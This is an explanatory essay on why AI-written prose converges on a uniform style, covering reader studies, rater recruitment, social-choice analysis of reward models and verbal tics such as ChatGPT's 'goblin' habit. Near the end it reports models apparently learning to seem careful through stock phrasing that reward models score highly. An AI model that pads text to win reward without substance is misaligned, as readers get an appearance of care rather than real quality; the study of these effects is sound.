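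Careless answers could explain part of the low figure. The researchers tried to limit them by requiring a written reason for every choice and excluding people who took less than 30 seconds per comparison or had AI write their reasons. Random choices would also pull the result toward 50%, so they can't have produced the general readers' lean toward AI. More likely, many pairs were closely matched, or these readers want different things. Either way, general readers favor AI only slightly on average, and they often disagree with each other.

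### Prose that general readers liked better

The general readers' second result matters more for explaining default prose. They chose the prompted models over human writers 57% of the time and the fine-tuned models over human writers 70% of the time, and the 95% intervals for the two odds ratios are far apart (1.53 to 2.15 and 4.41 to 6.66). If general readers liked the models' usual prose best, the fine-tuned models shouldn't have done so much better.

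This evidence is indirect, because readers compared each kind of AI text only with human passages. The Bradley–Terry formula can roughly estimate the result of a direct comparison. The prompted models' advantage over the human writers corresponds to a score gap of about 0.30, and the fine-tuned models' advantage to about 0.85. The difference of 0.55 implies that general readers would choose a fine-tuned passage over a prompted one about 63% of the time. But the formula assumes a single scale of preference, which may not describe readers who agree so little.

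The two conditions also differ in that the first averages three models and 50 authors, while the second covers only GPT-4o and 30 authors, with one AI passage for each. Comparing them author by author removes some of this difference. For 24 of the 30 authors, the AI's share of the quality choices was higher after fine-tuning, with a median gain of 13.4 percentage points. That comparison pools the two groups of readers, but general readers made most of the judgments.

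It is less clear what general readers liked about the fine-tuned prose. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were much less likely to choose a prompted passage that scored high on the detector, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers didn't penalize detectable passages, whether prompted or fine-tuned. Removing the marks of AI writing may therefore explain much of the change in experts' preferences, while general readers may have responded to something else the models learned from the books.

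A flawed reward is only one possible reason developers' training had not already produced prose like this. Raters mostly compare answers that a model already writes, and the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to where it started, so the usual style could be the raters' favorite among the options they saw even if they would like a book-trained style more. A chat model also has to handle every kind of request, whereas each fine-tuned copy imitated one author. To test whether the reward is at fault, researchers could have general readers compare prompted and fine-tuned passages, then check which ones a reward model scores higher.

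### What each group rewards

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons the same 28 experts and 131 general readers gave for their choices. General readers most often praised a passage because it flowed well, was clear or was easier to follow. When they called a passage moving or beautiful, they seldom explained why. One of them, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace is known for very long sentences, so this would be a mistake in judging which passage resembles him more, but it is a reasonable complaint in judging which is better written.

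Experts wrote more and pointed to particular lines. They praised specific images and a convincing narrator, and marked passages down for explaining too much. Two experts separately criticized the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for this. One said the narrator kept spelling out a class difference that the characters' behavior already showed, and the other objected to a heavily expository sentence about a restaurant. Experts also agreed about what worked; two praised the same image of a blue pot in an imitation of Cheryl Strayed.

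By majority vote, these experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, but the AI passage in 62.2% of the fine-tuned pairs. (Taking the majority of three judgments exaggerates a lean, so the first figure is higher than the individual choices would suggest.) The experts liked the fine-tuned AI passages more, but these were new passages, so no expert reversed an earlier judgment.

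In interviews afterward, 21 of the writers learned which of their preferred passages were by AI. One said she had looked mainly for readability and might have picked the easier passage over the more unusual one. Another said that first impressions favor prose that seems smooth or polished. If they are right, quick comparisons can push even experts toward fluent prose. But both were explaining a choice they now had reason to regret, and several other writers called the discovery frightening or distressing, so these accounts may not describe what they were thinking at the time.

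Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for different kinds of readers without first sorting them by expertise. They combined five datasets, which together covered 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and how much the mood varies. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two stories that reader would rate higher. They grouped readers by the features that mattered most to these predictions.

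Participants fell into two groups. The first consisted mostly of general readers, and its choices depended more on readability, sentence structure and range of vocabulary. The second included most of the critics and professional writers, and its choices depended more on range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone. Literature students were spread across both. From the stories each group favored, Marco and colleagues infer that general readers like rich sentences that remain easy to read, while experts like a less cheerful tone, greater shifts in mood and less predictable connections between sentences.

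The text's predictability to a language model was about equally useful for predicting choices in both groups. This doesn't rule out a stronger typicality bias in general readers than in experts, because the measure doesn't show whether each group favored or avoided predictable text.

Readers chose AI stories 57.6% of the time in a dataset judged by business students, 23.0% in one judged by literature students, and 13.1% and 2.2% in two judged by experts. But the stories also differed between datasets. The business students compared film synopses by a small language model with synopses by average writers, while the human stories in the 2.2% dataset came from *The New Yorker*. The split between the two groups of readers may partly reflect these differences, because a feature predicts choices better when the stories vary more in that feature. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is better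 evidence that readers themselves differ, because both of its groups judged the same pairs.

### Who rates training data

None of these people supplied the ratings that developers used to train the models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba have published about their raters and found that most of the detail dates from 2022 and 2023.

The fullest account of the raters is for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. Just over half lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. They scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. They also answered questions about whether an answer followed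 the instruction, gave harmful advice or contained violent content, among other things. None of these questions concerned originality. OpenAI told them to treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion when they labeled training data.

For an early project, Anthropic recruited American workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and later through Upwork, and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Alibaba's criteria for one of its Qwen models included conciseness and relevance. Google named creativity as an aim for Gemini, but Chalkidis found no account of how the company put that aim into practice.

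A rater who follows such instructions may choose the story that best fits the request while thinking another is better written. A reward learned from those choices could match the ratings and still not reflect even the raters' own taste in fiction.

How companies select raters also affects whose taste the ratings represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that OpenAI used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cutoff when it chose raters for InstructGPT. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have the authority to decide because they represent the public. InstructGPT's raters had the first role, and its researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

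Ratings collected in this way come from people chosen partly because they agreed with a company's researchers, so "average taste" is a misleading description. However, much of OpenAI's screening concerned sensitive content and may have had little effect on style. Coyne adds that agreement among raters is a sensible check when they are supposed to reproduce the developers' judgment or report facts, but the wrong one when they represent a population's tastes, because the ratings should then also record their disagreement. On this view, a kappa of 0.08 is no reason to discard the general readers' judgments. A company that removed raters for disagreeing with the others would make its raters look more uniform in taste than its readers are.

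Companies have since disclosed much less about their raters and come to rely more on data generated by models. Journalists have supplied some of the missing information. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors and check whether they use AI to do the work. Several contractors reportedly lost their jobs for doing so. A rater who lets a chatbot choose between two answers passes on the chatbot's preferences, which may already favor familiar prose.

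Some of today's raters may resemble the MFA readers more than the people on Prolific. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the workforce that trains AI models now includes underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* profiles reporters who do this work, one of them for Meta. But hiring writers does not guarantee that ratings reflect a writer's taste, because a novelist asked which answer is more helpful may choose much as anyone else would.

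### Better judgment or a minority taste?

Experts may reject the models' usual prose because they notice faults that other readers miss. Their higher agreement supports this view, as do cases where two experts independently found the same fault in a passage. They also chose fine-tuned AI passages over those by other MFA writers, so they weren't simply loyal to the kind of prose their own programs produce.

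Agreement can also come from shared training. All the experts lived in the United States and were aged between 25 and 35, and nearly all were enrolled in or had completed an MFA. One said that students arrive at these programs having read "all the same books". Another compared the uniform voice of AI to the "homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs". The fine-tuned models had learned from acclaimed literary authors, whom MFA students often try to imitate. The experts' preference for these models therefore also fits a minority taste formed by their reading and training.

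When general readers were shown the author's original and asked about style, they chose the fine-tuned model's passage 80% of the time, slightly more often than the experts did. If the models trained on an author's books did come closer to that author's style, general readers noticed it. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the first view, that general readers can't see the difference.

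Fine-tuning also raised both groups' judgments of the AI's quality relative to human writers, by about 1.33 on the Bradley–Terry scale for experts and 0.55 for general readers. Experts' objections to the usual AI prose are therefore probably not just a professional quirk, since general readers also liked the fine-tuned prose more. But general readers preferred the AI to the human writers even before fine-tuning, so they must weigh some qualities differently than experts do.

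An expert may spot an over-explained scene that a general reader misses, but whether a story should leave more for the reader to work out is a matter of taste. Coyne argues that questions of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, have no objectively correct answer. If so, neither experts nor the majority have special authority to settle them. He thinks developers may decide, perhaps with evidence about what their customers like. His argument is more convincing for a chatbot's tone than for the quality of a story, since many readers believe a story can be better than they first thought.

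An experiment could test how much of the gap comes from faults that general readers miss. Researchers could show these readers the experts' criticisms of both passages in a pair, without naming the source, and ask them to choose again a week later. If many switched to the experts' choice, they had probably missed something they care about the first time. If they could point out the over-explaining in a passage and still preferred it, their taste would differ from the experts'. Rewarding a model for matching the experts' choices would then give these readers prose they like less.

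## What happens when many raters are turned into one reward?

Readers disagree about prose, but standard training gives each answer a single reward. Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model to everyone's ratings settle the disagreement with a voting rule, whether or not they meant to choose one. That rule tends to favor answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love. So when readers have strong and varied tastes, the reward can favor prose that few of them would pick first.

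### The voting rule inside the Bradley–Terry model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that scores fitted to the choices of raters with different preferences rank answers by Borda count. The paper defines an answer's Borda count as the probability that a random rater prefers it to another random answer to the same prompt.

The proof is short, and Halpern and colleagues trace its main equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking tournament players. Fitting adjusts the scores until no change would improve the predictions. At that point, every answer y satisfies

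average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y over z)

Both averages run over the answers z that y might be compared with. Here σ is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the score gap, and P(y over z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z. The right side is y's Borda score. The left side is an increasing function of r(y), and the function is the same for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score also has a higher fitted score.

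The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score, but real training falls short of this. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that each rater sees only a few answers, that raters may not represent the wider population, and that the reward model must also score answers nobody has rated. To score those, the model relies on features that answers share, which can cause errors that Borda count never makes. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward built as a weighted sum of features can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. A real reward model therefore only approximates Borda count.

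*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses five people's rankings of three colors to show how the rule can override a majority. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest reward although three of the five people like blue best. Red wins because everybody puts it above green, while two people put blue last.

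A single score per color also misrepresents what these people would choose. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores imply that 58% would pick red over blue, but only 40% would. A model that had moved from blue to red would therefore look overoptimized in the fresh-rater test, even though the reward, if fitted perfectly to unlimited data, would faithfully aggregate these people's preferences under Borda count.

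Which color wins also depends on which answers raters compare. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Blue also gets the highest reward if green makes up less than a fifth of the answers in the comparisons and red and blue share the rest equally. The language model that writes the candidates may produce many near-copies of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies can change the rewards of the other answers. One remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but somebody has to decide when two stories count as similar.

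Many developers collect several ratings of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats by majority. Blue would win under that rule, so this routine data-cleaning step can change which answer wins.

### When the common second choice wins

Suppose readers rank a lyrical, a plain and a spare version of the same scene. Forty percent put lyrical first, plain second and spare last, and another 40% choose the reverse order. The remaining 20% put plain first and split evenly on the other two.

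Plain prose beats lyrical 60% to 40%, because the readers who like spare prose best also prefer plain to lyrical. Plain beats spare by the same margin, and lyrical and spare tie. Plain therefore gets the highest reward, although only a fifth of the readers like it best. Its reward is again 0.41 higher than each of the others. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes all three styles equally often, about 97% of the trained model's output would be plain.

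This reward passes the fresh-rater test because it predicts every pairing exactly. The problem comes from choosing one style for everybody, not from Borda count, since majority rule would also pick plain. Counting only first choices would put plain last, but lyrical and spare would tie, and whichever won would be the least favorite of at least 40% of readers.

Halpern and colleagues report a classic criticism of Borda count, that broad, moderate approval can give bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. This resembles the usual complaint about AI prose, but it explains that prose only if the typical chatbot style really is a common second choice. The low agreement among general readers fits that idea, but it would fit equally well if most of them hardly cared which passage they got.

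In the 1990s, the artists Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid commissioned polls on what people like to see in paintings, then painted the results. *America's Most Wanted* is a landscape with a lake, deer and George Washington. The joke is that a picture assembled from popular features may be one that nobody wanted. In the three-style example, readers judge whole passages rather than separate features. But a reward model that adds up points for separate features could also favor a passage that no rater wanted.

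### What rankings leave out

Rankings show which style a reader prefers, but not by how much. Suppose the readers could rate each style from 0 to 10:

| Readers | Lyrical | Plain | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 20% | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 5.0 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

If everybody has to get the same style, plain is the best choice on average, and the reward correctly favors it. Giving each reader their favorite would raise the average to 10, which is 3.2 points more than with one shared style.

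If the two 6s were 2s, most readers would find plain prose dull and only slightly better than the style they dislike. Its average score would fall to 3.6, below the 5.0 for either alternative. But nobody's ranking would change, so a reward learned from rankings would still put plain prose first.

More data of the same kind can't fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people always choose what they value more, no method that uses only pooled comparisons can rank answers by average value in every case. They also show that Borda count gets the order right if, roughly, the amounts by which people's values differ from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Distinctive prose is likely to violate this condition because it divides readers more. In the table, values for lyrical prose run from 0 to 10, while those for plain prose run from 6 to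 10.

Real readers are less consistent, and their inconsistency partly shows how strongly they feel. A reader who only slightly prefers plain prose to spare prose will sometimes choose spare, which a reader who hates spare prose will almost never do. Suppose each reader follows a personal Bradley–Terry formula in which the score gap is half the difference in ratings. A reader then picks the higher-rated passage 99% of the time when the ratings are 10 and 0, and 73% of the time when they are 2 and 0.

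With these readers, plain wins 61% of its comparisons when the large groups rate it 6, but only 48% when they rate it 2, so the reward now correctly ranks it last in the second case. If the readers were four times as decisive, plain would win 59% even with a rating of 2, and the mistake would return. A little noise in people's choices can make the reward more accurate.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much value this missing information can cost. They define distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a training method achieves, in the worst case. Values run from 0 to 1, and a number s describes how decisive people are. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

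(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

The less decisive readers above correspond to s = 5, which gives about 2.5, so for some populations of such readers, any method would deliver only about 40% of the best possible average. As people become very decisive, the worst case for standard reward learning is at least about twice the lowest any method can achieve.

Typical losses may be much smaller. In the three-style example with ratings of 2 and fully decisive readers, the ratio is 5.0/3.6, or about 1.4. Distortion also compares a method only with the best single model for everybody. When the large groups rate the plain style at 6, there is no distortion, even though everyone in those groups would prefer a different style.

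Comparing responses to the same prompt also can't settle trade-offs between prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves this with two models, each better on one of two prompts. If one model writes better jokes and the other writes better elegies, comparing joke with joke and elegy with elegy doesn't show which model readers would prefer overall. Asking readers how much better each piece is would help, although two readers with equally strong preferences may give different scores. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time a rater takes to choose can also give information about how strong the preference is, and a company can record it without asking raters anything more.

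### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues would replace Borda count with maximal lotteries, a rule that assigns each answer a probability instead of naming one winner. The rule sets these probabilities so that, over many draws, raters prefer an answer drawn from them to one drawn from any other set of probabilities at least as often as the reverse.

If one answer beats each of the others by majority, the rule gives it a probability of 1. In the color example, the model would always answer blue. The rule mixes answers when the majorities form a cycle, as they do for the 23 voters and three story openings discussed earlier. For those voters, the maximal lottery is 27% A, 64% B and 9% C, whereas Borda count puts C first.

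For the three styles, though, maximal lotteries produce the plain style every time, whichever ratings the large groups give it. They also turn a 60% preference for one of two styles into 100% of the output. They correct cases where Borda count overrules a majority, but they protect a minority's taste only when no style beats each of the others by majority vote. Nobody knows how often preferences about prose form cycles of this kind, so maximal lotteries are a doubtful remedy for uniform writing.

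The case for it rests mostly on its guarantees. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that approximates maximal lotteries, achieves the smallest possible worst-case distortion, even when training must stay close to a reference model. Under that constraint, the distortion of standard reward learning can grow exponentially with s, and it can be unlimited if the two answers in each comparison aren't drawn independently. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also found in controlled experiments that Nash learning followed majority preferences better than standard training did.

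This makes training more complicated. Developers need a model that predicts the winner of any pair of answers, because a score for each answer can't represent a cycle. They then train the language model against rivals, usually versions of itself, until no rival would beat it in more than half of comparisons.

### Rewards that record disagreement

Another option is to keep the pooled ratings but have the reward model estimate how much people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method gives each answer a distribution of scores. In the simpler version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is

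Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The more people disagree about either answer, the closer the prediction gets to 50% for a given difference in means.

They tested the method on chatbot ratings that Anthropic had collected with two different questions. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and the reward model's training data didn't record which question a rater had answered. The method estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves rather than from factors missing from the data. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings and 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings, but only 0.53 for the two together, so the method detected the conflict between them.

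The researchers then scored each answer cautiously, using the 1st percentile of its distribution. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, they counted how often the harmful answer got a higher reward than a safe one. In the version that spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, cautious scoring cut this rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data had a rate of 25.1% and an accuracy of 68.2%.

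Caution of this kind would probably make fiction blander, because it penalizes any style that a few readers dislike. A developer who wanted distinctive prose could instead score each answer by a high percentile of its ratings. In the table above, the 75th percentile is 10 for lyrical and spare but 6 for plain. But careless ratings also widen the distribution, so this reward could favor text that divided raters only because some misread it.

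In the three-style example, a single score per style predicts the pooled choices exactly, so no one can tell from them that lyrical prose divides readers. A population with no strong tastes and a slight liking for plain prose would produce the same percentages. To tell the two populations apart, researchers need to know which choices came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that in some simple models of preference, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole mix of tastes.

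### Separate rewards for groups of readers

Once developers know which rater made each choice, they can sort raters into groups and fit a reward to each group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) uses these rewards to train one model for everybody. For each group, it calculates the average reward minus the KL penalty, and training maximizes the lowest of these values. The idea comes from the egalitarian principle of judging a society by how its worst-off members fare.

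When the large groups rate plain prose at 6, this method still produces only plain prose, since any mixture would give at least one group a lower average. When they rate it at 2, and if we ignore the KL penalty, the method produces lyrical prose half the time and spare prose half the time, so every group averages 5. The method therefore restores variety when the compromise is bad enough. Neither Borda count nor a maximal lottery does this if readers always choose the style they rate higher.

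Finding the worst-off group requires comparing satisfaction between groups, which Bradley–Terry scores don't allow because they have no natural zero. The method also lets a small, hard-to-please group determine what everybody reads. That may be reasonable when a bad answer could harm people in that group, but it is harder to defend when they would just find a story dull.

Developers can also keep the groups' preferences separate. Halpern and colleagues list several ways to do this, including showing readers several answers, matching each reader to a group, and picking a group at random for each answer. If plain prose is rated 6, picking groups at random in proportion to their size gives an average value of 5.4, compared with 6.8 for always writing plainly, because most readers get a style meant for another group. Showing all three versions gives every reader a favorite, but they have to read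 three passages to find it.

### One reward per reader

Matching prose to readers only works if their tastes are predictable. The best evidence on this for fiction and poetry comes from *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025). Sixty paid participants each judged 100 pairs of passages, choosing between two passages of about 150 words each time. Most passages came from classic and modern fiction, poetry and a Reddit forum, and language models wrote some of the others. Three people judged each pair, and their average Fleiss' kappa was 0.14, which means that two readers agreed about 57% of the time.

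Readers agreed so little that even a perfect model of the whole population's taste could predict an individual's choice at most about 69% of the time. Chung's team trained a separate reward model for each reader on 90 of that reader's choices and tested it on the other 10, with an average accuracy of 75.8%. A model trained on the pooled data predicted the majority's choice 67.7% of the time.

The personal figure is too high, however, because the researchers tested each model after each of ten rounds of training and reported its best result. With only ten test pairs, the best of ten independent sets of random guesses would average about 74% correct. Results from successive rounds are related, so the real inflation must be smaller, but the published average doesn't show how much smaller. The pooled model had about 200 test pairs each time, so the best of ten sets of random guesses would average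 only about 55%. The gap between 75.8% and 67.7% is therefore weak evidence that personal taste is easier to predict.

Commercial language models predicted average taste better than individual taste. With no examples, OpenAI's o4-mini predicted the majority's choice about as well as the trained pooled model. Given five of a reader's own choices, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 correctly predicted that reader's other choices only about 55–56% of the time. This fits the idea that these models have learned what people in general like, though five examples give little information about a reader's taste.

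Other studies found little gain from personal information. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) recorded 44,226 choices by 8,167 players of interactive stories, who usually picked what happened next from four options. Always predicting the most popular option was right 36.4% of the time. A method that finds players with similar tastes was right 37.7% of the time, and GPT-5 with each player's history was right 34.2% of the time. The average player made only about five choices, so there was little history to use, and players were choosing plot events, not prose style.

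*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) analyzed 29,347 chatbot answers rated by 1,396 people who had first said which qualities mattered to them. Personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the pooled ratings improved them by 1.11. People who valued a quality preferred models that others saw as strong in it, but they didn't favor answers that scored higher on text-based measures of it. Chung's team likewise found that readers' descriptions of their own taste added little to what their choices showed. Letting readers tick "rich language" on a settings page is therefore unlikely to replace asking them to compare texts.

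Chung and colleagues' participants needed two to five hours to compare 100 pairs and complete a survey, and each received $100. The personal models reached about 70% accuracy with only 15 choices, which would take roughly 20 to 45 minutes at the same pace, but the same inflation affects this accuracy figure.

Once a reader's choices can be predicted, a model also has to write what that reader likes. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), Shen, Wu and colleagues do this without training a new model for each person. For stories, they trained 16 versions of a small model, each to score well on a different measure. They use a person's choices to estimate how much each measure matters to that person, then average the 16 versions' parameters using those weights. Someone who prefers stylistically rich stories gets a different blend from someone who wants clear and accessible ones.

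With 100 choices, the personal blend beat an equal blend of all 16 versions in 64.3% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, and with 500 choices, it won 76.1%. The blend won only 36.1% of comparisons against a separate model trained for each person with DPO when there were 100 choices, but the two were about even with 500. Blending therefore saves computation but performs somewhat worse than separate training when data are scarce.

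The readers in these tests were mostly language models playing characters, and a single researcher provided the only human check. Their data was also cleaner than people's would be, because the team discarded ties and choices that changed when the two stories swapped places. Real readers might need to make many more comparisons for the same benefit. *StoryLens* (2026) instead rewrites existing stories to suit preference profiles based on Goodreads, a book review site. It reports a better match to those profiles than strong general models and other personalization methods, but only for English literary stories.

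Even successful personalization would mainly make the prose vary from one reader to another. If a developer trains a model with a small β on the reward of a reader who likes lyrical prose, that reader may get the same kind of lyrical passage every time. Halpern and colleagues add that fitting a model to each user can narrow what people encounter and reinforce the views they already hold. A reward learned from 100 past choices can only favor what those choices suggest a reader likes, but readers often find new favorites in books they wouldn't have chosen.

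## Do raters who see one answer at a time miss the cost of repetition?

A reward model scores one answer at a time, whether developers fit it to everybody's choices or to one reader's. Raters usually compare a few answers to a single prompt. Neither can take into account how often a phrase appears in the language model's answers to other prompts. A phrase could therefore deserve its rating in each answer but become tiresome across thousands of them, even if the reward model predicts every choice correctly.

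In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what a passage needs to communicate. Frequency alone doesn't make a phrase a tic, since technical terms often need repeating. A rater who sees only two short answers can't identify a tic, because that requires seeing the phrase many times in comparable contexts or in one long conversation.

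### A phrase that pleases at first

Suppose a rhetorical device adds 0.2 to a reader's liking for what they read the first time they meet it, and 0.05 less with each further meeting:

| Meeting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.25 |

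The sixth use is the first to lower the total, which turns negative at the tenth. A rater who sees the device only once always likes it. If these numbers are on the Bradley–Terry scale, that rater chooses an answer with the device over an otherwise equally good one without it 55% of the time.

Training can then make the device common enough to do harm. If the reference model uses it in 10% of answers, an accurate reward with β = 0.1 raises that to about 45%. Someone who reads 20 answers then sees it about nine times instead of twice, and their total gain falls from 0.35 to zero. This reader would be happiest with four or five uses, as would someone who reads 100 answers. That is 20–25% of answers for the first reader but only 4–5% for the second, so no fixed score for the device can suit both.

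One weakness in the argument is that raters also see the device repeatedly. A person who compares answers all day soon passes the fifth encounter with it, and at the tenth would choose the answer containing it only 44% of the time. Experienced raters should therefore push the model away from its habits. They can't when both answers contain the device, because their choice then doesn't record their dislike of it. They also might not if they judge each answer as a new user would. Developers could test the argument if they keep each rater's choices in order. If it is right about a phrase, raters should choose answers containing that phrase less often as they gain experience.

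OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that seemed harmless in single answers. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. One "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, the company writes, but over several generations of models the habit became hard to miss. OpenAI's evaluations hadn't caught it. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and when OpenAI investigated, a researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked to include the word.

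OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers without the personality, and some of the model's answers that mentioned goblins ended up in the training data for later models.

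The case shows how rewarding a feature in single answers can make it a habit across a whole product. It doesn't show that raters missed the cost of repetition, because OpenAI doesn't report that people chose the answers with goblins. The reward may have overrated those answers from the start.

### "Rather than" in research papers

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues studied a more ordinary phrase, "rather than", in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. NLP is natural language processing, the field that includes language models. They compared 4,744 papers from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026 and found that the phrase had become more than seven times as common, rising from 0.13 to 0.99 uses per 1,000 words. The median paper had none in 2019 and six in 2026. Over the same period, "instead of" became about a third less common.

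Language models probably wrote part of this increase. When the team gave GPT-6 Sol the titles and abstracts of real papers and asked it to write the rest, it used "rather than" about twice per 1,000 words. Three recent Claude models used it 0.7 to 1.2 times. GPT-4o, from 2024, used it no more often than people did in 2019.

Two of the researchers then labeled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate. They saw each use with the sentences before and after it, in random order and without knowing which paper it came from. One found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying and the other 8.3%. For 2019, the figures were 1.6% and zero. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying. One marked 91 and the other 66. Both marked only 19 of the same uses, though chance would have produced about six.

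Even a low rate of annoyance affects many papers. If each use has a probability p of annoying a reader, independently of the others, a paper with k uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each use has an independent 11.5% chance of annoying a reader, a paper with six uses has a 52% chance of containing at least one that does. The researchers estimate that 51% of the 2026 papers contain a use that would annoy the first annotator and 42% contain one that would annoy the second, compared with at most about 1% of the 2019 papers. Authors who use the phrase very often don't seem to use it more carefully, since both annotators found 12% of the uses in their papers annoying.

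This calculation shows how often readers run into an annoying use, but it doesn't show that raters miss any harm. Suppose nine uses out of ten each add 0.2 to a reader's liking and the tenth subtracts 1. Ten uses then add 0.8, and a hundred add 8. Raters who see one use at a time would sometimes see an annoying one, so their average choice would already reflect the harm. They miss some harm only if the uses affect one another, for example because each makes the next more tiresome or because one bad use spoils the rest of the paper. Zamaraeva's team leaves both possibilities for later research.

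### Do raters reward the phrase?

The team also looked for "rather than" in data used to train models. In HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which contain paired answers rated by humans, an answer with the phrase had 1.37 times the odds of being chosen in the first set and 1.24 times in the second, after adjusting for length. Between otherwise equal answers, raters would choose the one with the phrase 58% and 55% of the time. The smaller effect is a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.22, close to the 0.2 in the invented example. In two datasets rated by language models, the odds ratios were only 0.99 and 1.09.

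These figures are correlations. Raters may like a useful distinction that an answer draws with "rather than", and not the phrase itself. The figures also don't explain why this phrase in particular spread. HelpSteer3's raters favored "instead of" even more, with an odds ratio of 1.31, yet that phrase became rarer in papers.

To isolate the phrase, the researchers gave four open reward models several versions of 424 sentences from papers. The models scored the original sentence above a version with the "rather than" clause deleted in 76–89% of cases. Much of this preference was for the longer sentence, but the original still won in 67–71% of cases when another clause of the same length replaced the contrast. The result is less certain for the 2019 sentences, where only two of the four models clearly scored the original above the replacement. All four models also come from one family, and because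 each sentence had only one replacement, the scores can't separate the effect of the contrast from that of the particular thing it rejects.

Three of the four models gave the clause a larger bonus where the first annotator found it annoying than where that annotator accepted it, even after adjusting for its length. The second annotator's labels showed no such difference. If the first result holds for other readers, part of the problem is how reward models score a single sentence, and repetition isn't needed to explain that part.

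Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training models to seem honest and careful. A model can easily look careful by mentioning a stronger claim and declining to make it, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In one open dataset, whose creators assigned instructions to models at random, telling a model to be honest raised the odds of it using "rather than" by 15% compared with telling it to be helpful. The effect is small, and the models date from 2023.

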